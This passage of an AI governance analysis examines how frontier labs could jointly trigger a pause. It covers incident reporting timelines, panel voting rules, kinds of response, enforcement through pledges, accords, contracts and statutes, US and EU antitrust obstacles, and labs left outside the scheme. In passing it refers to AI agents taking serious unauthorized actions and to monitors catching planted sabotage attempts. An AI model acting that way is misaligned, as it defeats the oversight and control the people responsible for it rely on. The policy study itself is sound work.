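| Jointly hired auditor | Whatever the contract grants | Good only with secure funding and tenure | Contractual | Members in any country |

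No candidate is good at all four jobs, but the candidates complement each other. Embedded evaluators, paid from a common fund and assigned by lottery, could verify the figures. A small office could collect and add up the figures, and a panel with no ties to the labs could declare crossings. A government would be the natural body to appoint the panel, because labs could not then remove members who displeased them.

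### From report to declaration

In the earlier example, the five labs had to act when their agents took more than ten serious unauthorized actions in a quarter. To shorten the delay, the labs could report monthly and apply the limit to the total for the past three months. If they averaged five incidents a quarter, checking three times as often would raise the chance of a false alarm in a quarter from 1.4% to at most 4.1%.

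| Days after the month ends | Step | Default if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Each lab submits its count and the supporting logs | The office enters twice the lab's highest monthly count of the past year |
| 7 | The office publishes the provisional total | The panel receives the counts directly |
| 14 | Evaluators check the logs and correct the counts | The submitted counts stand |
| 16 | The panel meets if the total is above ten | The crossing proceeds to declaration |
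| 19 | The panel's last day to set the crossing aside | The crossing stands |
| 20 | The response begins | The panel refers any lab that hasn't acted for enforcement |
| 24 | The labs' last day to appeal | The declaration is final |
| 38 | A separate appeal panel rules | The crossing stands |

The response to an incident early in a month could come about 50 days later. With that delay, the labs would have to set their trigger for an indicator that doubled every four months at about 75% of the level they wanted to avoid, compared with 42% under the five-month timetable considered earlier. For sudden dangers, evaluators should be able to call an emergency meeting, at which the panel could declare a crossing within 48 hours even if the total was below ten.

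The panel's default can greatly affect whether a crossing triggers a stoppage. Suppose the panel has five members, and the evidence is so ambiguous that each independently has a 60% chance of believing the crossing is real. If four votes are needed to declare a crossing, the panel will declare one 34% of the time. If the crossing stands unless four members vote to set it aside, it will stand 91% of the time, because most disagreements then end in a stoppage. The second rule keeps most of the certainty of an automatic trigger while letting the panel correct an obvious mistake.

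A lab could appeal on the grounds that the office had added wrongly or that an incident didn't meet the definition, but not that stopping was too expensive. The response should continue during the appeal, or every lab would appeal to gain time. If a six-month stoppage cost a lab $40 million, spread evenly, a mistake corrected on day 38 would cost it about $8 million, which the common fund could repay.

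The response should end automatically once the total meets the release condition, unless four panel members vote to extend it by one quarter. Labs that have been idle for months will be especially eager to report low figures, so evaluators should check every lab's full logs, rather than a sample, before the response ends.

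## What a crossing obliges labs to do, and what could make it binding

Once a panel declares a crossing, each lab needs to know exactly what it must do and for how long. It also needs a strong reason to comply, because a lab that keeps working while its rivals stop can gain a great deal.

### Four kinds of response

Labs can respond to a crossing by halting training, slowing research, holding back releases or adding safeguards. In late 2026, Anthropic announced mild versions of all four for itself, which Parekh summarizes.

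| Response | Anthropic's version | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to training | Starts pretraining its next model in January at the earliest, not in November | Research and the use of existing models |
| Slower pace | Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Capabilities research with older models, and safety work with the new one |
| Withheld releases | Holds back general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve | Training and internal use |
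| Added safeguards | Restricts the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and is moving over 100 more people to safety and security | All other work |

The right response depends on what the indicator measures. Withholding releases helps against customer misuse but does nothing about agents that misbehave inside the lab. A halt to training delays stronger models, though the lab can accumulate better methods in the meantime. Added safeguards disrupt labs the least, so labs would probably accept them most readily, but auditors may struggle to tell real improvements from existing safeguards with new labels.

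A slowdown can be too mild to matter much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months. Both delays would be shorter in practice, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

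### Equal and proportional burdens

The simplest rule is that every lab stops for the same length of time. In the earlier free-riding example, a stoppage cost each of five labs $40 million, or $200 million in total. The labs could instead divide the $200 million according to how much each contributed to the crossing, for instance by having the labs with the most incidents stop longest. One more unit of risky work would then raise a lab's expected cost in two ways, by making a stoppage more likely and by increasing the lab's share of the $200 million.

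The figures below assume a threshold of 70 units, noise of 10 units and five labs that each do the same amount of risky work. They show how much a lab loses, on average, by doing one more unit of that work.

| Total risky work | Equal burdens | Proportional burdens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | $0.2 million | $0.3 million |
| 60 units | $1.0 million | $1.4 million |
| 70 units | $1.6 million | $2.7 million |
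| 90 units | $0.2 million | $2.0 million |

As before, a unit earns the lab $1 million, so labs with equal burdens stop adding risky work at about 60 units. With proportional burdens, they stop at about 57, which lowers the chance of a crossing from about one in six to about one in ten. The difference is bigger well past the threshold, where proportional burdens still restrain labs and equal burdens don't, because a lab with a better record gets a shorter stoppage under proportional burdens.

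However, proportional burdens make underreporting more attractive. At the threshold, hiding one unit saves a lab $2.7 million instead of $1.6 million, so with a 10% chance of an audit, the fine needed to deter it rises from $16 million to $27 million. The rule also can't work for dangers nobody can trace to particular labs. A sensible compromise would be a short stoppage for every lab, followed by a longer one for those whose verified incidents contributed most.

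### When the response ends

In June, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted by Felstead). The condition for lifting a pause therefore needs a test, a measuring period and someone to apply them. If incidents triggered the pause, the test can be a lower incident count. Capabilities don't fall during a pause, so a pause they triggered needs a different test. That test could require labs to show that their safeguards have caught up, for example that their monitors detect a set share of planted sabotage attempts.

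The condition should also set rules for restarting and an expiry date, as the WHO's temporary recommendations do. If five labs each hold back a finished model for three months and then release on the same day, outside testers will have five new models to examine at once. Staggering the releases would avoid this but give the first lab an advantage, so the members might have to draw lots for the order.

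### Conditional pledges

The weakest source of obligation is a lab's public statement of what it would do if others did the same. In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that, given systems for checking compliance, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did too. It wanted several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions.

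Anthropic's June statement expresses an expectation, not a promise, and it depends on verification systems that don't yet exist. The company's position may also have changed since then. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He still favors slowing down, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. The June statement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic would slow down than that it would stop or pause.

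Conditional pledges can also produce a deadlock. If five labs each promise to stop once the other four have stopped, all five can continue indefinitely without breaking their promises. The usual solution is a document that takes effect for everyone when the last named party signs.

OpenAI's charter contains an older conditional pledge, discussed in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But the charter doesn't define "safety-conscious" or specify who would estimate the chance, so OpenAI could always decide that the condition hadn't been met.

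### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control at each company that trains and deploys frontier models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
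2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

None of the four layers includes a threshold, a pooled figure or a duty to stop. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." A collective tripwire assumes nearly the opposite, that each company must sometimes act because of what the others have done. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and could use those meetings to negotiate a shared trigger.

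Trump called the accord "morally binding," but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, and breaking a public promise might count as misleading them, but Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors.

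Those involved disagreed about how much the accord settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. The accord would at least be a useful basis for a tripwire, since an outside auditor could check the figures a lab submitted and a board committee could make sure the lab carried out the required response.

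### Contracts

A contract is stronger because a court can enforce it. Each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to act whenever the auditor declared a crossing. But courts normally award damages for what the other party has lost, and an auditor loses very little if a lab keeps training. Each lab would therefore have to put down a deposit that it would forfeit if it didn't comply. If a lab could gain $500 million by training through a stoppage, and the chance of detection were 80%, the deposit would have to exceed $500 million / 0.8 = $625 million.

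In a multilateral contract, the labs make their promises to each other. A lab that stopped while a rival continued could claim for a real loss, so the contract would have more force. But American courts generally enforce damages agreed in advance only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, and may strike them down as a penalty if they are far higher. Courts also usually refuse to enforce agreements that break antitrust law, so an unlawful contract could expose the labs to lawsuits without binding any of them.

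| Source of obligation | Whom the lab answers to | If the lab doesn't act | US antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | The public | Bad publicity | Low if each lab decides alone |
| White House accord | The public and the White House | Bad publicity | Low as written |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor | Loss of a deposit | Moderate |
| Multilateral contract | The other labs | Damages or agreed payments | High |
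| Statute | The state | Fines and court orders | Very low if the law requires the response |

### The American antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. Felstead explains that labs that paused together would be rivals agreeing to hold back their products, so a court might well treat the pause as a limit on output.

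Even if the labs persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, they might still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided that competition was good, and the engineers couldn't ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession. The labs' argument sounds similar, because they too would claim that competition in their industry is dangerous.

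Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. A court might therefore view a monitored pause with a clear trigger more favorably. But a lab's lawyers have to weigh years of litigation and the threat of treble damages, even if the lab would probably win. Suppose a six-month stoppage made a subscription worth $2 less a month to each of 20 million subscribers. Treble damages on their $240 million loss would be $720 million, far more than the $40 million that the stoppage cost each lab in the earlier example.

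The features that make a pause work also make it easier to challenge under antitrust law. To win under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff must prove that the companies made an agreement. A signed commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties are strong evidence of one. Felstead thinks separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed evaluation would still reduce another lab's output.

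The design of a collective tripwire can reduce its antitrust risk somewhat. A cap on total chip-hours would look much like a cartel's production quota, whereas a trigger based on verified incidents restricts nothing until something has gone wrong. Requiring added safeguards also resembles an ordinary safety standard more than requiring a halt to training does. These differences would probably help labs defend the agreement under the rule of reason, though no court seems to have tested them.

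### A lawsuit over the slowdown

The risk is already real. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow their progress after Amodei's September essay, and that this slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

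The Sherman Act case rests almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei wrote that labs would need a narrow government waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and his policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs cite this sequence as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead anyway.

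No court appears to have ruled on the claims yet. The companies' obvious defense is that agreeing with an essay isn't the same as agreeing to limit output. A collective tripwire would remove that defense, because the labs would have signed a document specifying when each must stop.

### Guidance, exemptions and duties

The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened a public inquiry into new ones. Felstead suggests that new guidelines include safe harbors for AI safety research. Labs can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan, through a process called a business review. Neither guidance nor a review would stop subscribers or a state attorney general from suing.

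Past guidance might also require data too old to be useful for AI. Until 2023, the agencies had a safe harbor for pooling data in health care. It required an outsider to collect the data, the figures to be more than three months old, and at least five firms to contribute, with none accounting for more than 25% of any total. Five labs would be just enough, but they wouldn't qualify if one of them exceeded the 25% limit. If the indicator doubled every four months, a three-month delay would mean the labs had to set their trigger at 59% of the level they wanted to avoid.

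Congress has already protected some cooperation between competitors. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $240 million instead of $720 million in the example. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes extending it to temporary restrictions tied to a specific safety trigger. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange data on cyber threats. A similar law for AI could let labs pool their incident counts, but it wouldn't cover a stoppage.

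The labs have sought a much broader antitrust exemption. They asked both Congress and federal regulators for one that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defense bill.

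Opposition to an antitrust exemption is strong, however. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

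Critics of an antitrust exemption have a point, because one wide enough to cover any slowdown would also cover an agreement to delay products for profit. An exemption for a collective tripwire could be much narrower, covering only agreements on a published trigger, an outside certifier and a response with an end date. Prices, customers and product plans would remain subject to ordinary antitrust law.

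Some lawyers think the labs need less antitrust protection than they claim. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether labs that slow their releases for safety need special protection or can rely on existing principles. Existing law probably allows shared tests and pooled counts but is much less likely to allow a joint halt, so both sides could be right about different parts of a tripwire.

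The most reliable remedy is a law that orders labs to stop at a specified threshold, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. Official encouragement gives them much less protection. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price. They later argued that federal officials had known and approved, but the Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 1940. The president's signature on the accord would therefore do little to protect a stoppage that the labs arranged among themselves.

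### European competition law

A global stoppage would also have to comply with European Union law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production or technical development. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Unlike American per se rules, the treaty lets companies justify any such agreement if it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition.

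Two cases show how EU competition law limits agreements between competitors. Irish beef processors agreed to cut their industry's capacity by 25%, with those that stayed in business paying those that left. In 2008, the EU's highest court ruled that the agreement's purpose was itself anticompetitive, although the processors could still try to justify it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

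In 1999, the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers, who together accounted for more than 95% of European sales, to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The Commission counted the benefit to society from lower pollution as well as the savings on electricity bills. Labs that agreed to withhold a dangerous type of model could make a similar argument, and it would probably persuade the Commission more easily than an American court. A general halt to research would be much harder to defend, because it would limit technical development directly.

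### Clauses that loosen safeguards

The labs' existing frameworks can loosen commitments in response to rivals, whereas a collective tripwire would tighten them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. OpenAI had a similar clause in 2025. Mengesha praises Anthropic's clause for being conditional and transparent, as a good shared rule should be, but points out that it relaxes commitments.

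Suppose five labs each run a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, and one drops its safeguards, which doubles its risk to 2%. If the risks are independent, the industry's risk rises from 4.9% to 5.9%. If the other four use their competitor clauses and their risk also doubles to 2% each, the industry's risk reaches 9.6%. If a collective tripwire makes them each halve their risk to 0.5% instead, the industry's risk falls to 3.9%.

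The clauses have a reasonable justification when the danger is misuse. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will choose the least protected model, so strict safeguards on the others may prevent little harm. This argument doesn't work for loss of control, because a rival's badly supervised agents don't make a lab's own agents any safer. Members of a tripwire could therefore keep the clauses for narrowly defined misuse, forbid them for everything else, and suspend them entirely after a crossing.

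### Legislation

Amodei's November outline is the most detailed plan for a statute from a lab's leader. Parekh describes its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block releases and internal training. The other parts are embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and capability thresholds that would block any model that crossed them without matching gains in safety and security.

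The last part would provide most of what a collective tripwire needs, including a legal duty and someone with the power to stop training. But it would measure each company's models separately, so it is a common limit rather than a collective tripwire. To turn it into one, Congress would have to tell a regulator which figures to pool and which restrictions to impose on every company after a crossing.

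A federal law along these lines doesn't look imminent. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked, and Trump opposes new AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The bills Amodei backs by name are instead meant to help restrain China's AI development. Mowshowitz lists three that Amodei wants in the defense bill: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

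Governments can sometimes act without a new law. In June, according to Fortune (2026), the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before allowing them back. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission order a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. A state can use such powers to bind a lab quickly, but officials apply them to particular models, not to the whole field.

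### Labs outside the scheme

Chinese developers are the most important outsiders. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so Anthropic's six-week training delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Two three-month stoppages would use up a six-month lead if Chinese labs kept their pace. They might slow down, because developers who are behind learn partly from the leaders' published research and released models, and would have less to learn from during a stoppage.

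Tighter controls on chip exports could lengthen the lead and so allow longer stoppages, but they might also make China less willing to cooperate. The White House took a first step toward cooperation in September, when it moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The two countries could eventually use such a hotline to exchange counts for a shared total, although no agreement obliges either of them to act on those counts.

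Open-weight models are a problem whoever makes them, because a lab can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If openly available models trail the frontier by six months, withholding a dangerous capability gives the world about six months to prepare for it. Members would have to wait until a crossing had become unlikely before publishing weights, and report planned releases in advance.

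A statute could cover any new lab as soon as it came within, say, six months of the frontier, whereas a contract would need the lab's consent. The members should also agree not to rent out chips left idle by a stoppage, because a new lab could use them to do the work the members had stopped.

### How much of the frontier a scheme must cover

If outsiders take over the work that members give up, a stoppage costs the members money without making anyone safer. Let s be the members' share of all frontier work, and suppose that outsiders take over a fraction 1 - s of the risky work that members stop doing. Let m be the danger of a unit of work done outside the scheme, compared with one done inside. Let k be the cost of the stoppage as a fraction of the harm it would prevent if nobody replaced the work. The stoppage is worthwhile when

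s > 1 - (1 - k) / m.

| Cost compared with the harm prevented (k) | Outsiders equally dangerous (m = 1) | Twice as dangerous (m = 2) | Three times as dangerous (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 73% |
| 40% | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 87% |

If outsiders are about as careful as members, a fairly small group can justify a response that puts little burden on its members. If outsiders are two or three times as dangerous, the group needs to cover roughly 60% to 90% of the frontier. The closure of Hawaii's swordfish fishery, for example, covered too little of the fishing and may have increased the number of turtles caught. The table's assumption about how much of the stopped work outsiders would replace is crude. They would struggle to replace much frontier research within a few weeks, so short stoppages could work with lower coverage than the table implies, while long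 ones might need more.

When a single model could cause the harm, the right measure is how far the members are ahead of the best outsider, not their market share. A scheme that included every leading American lab but no Chinese one could delay a dangerous capability by at most its members' lead of 6 to 12 months, even if it covered 90% of frontier work.

Members will probably want to be free to resume if an outsider catches up. But if the response ended automatically when that happened, one careless developer could release everyone else from their obligations, which is the same flaw the competitor clauses have. The contract or statute could instead require the panel to meet within days and decide whether continued restraint would reduce the risk.
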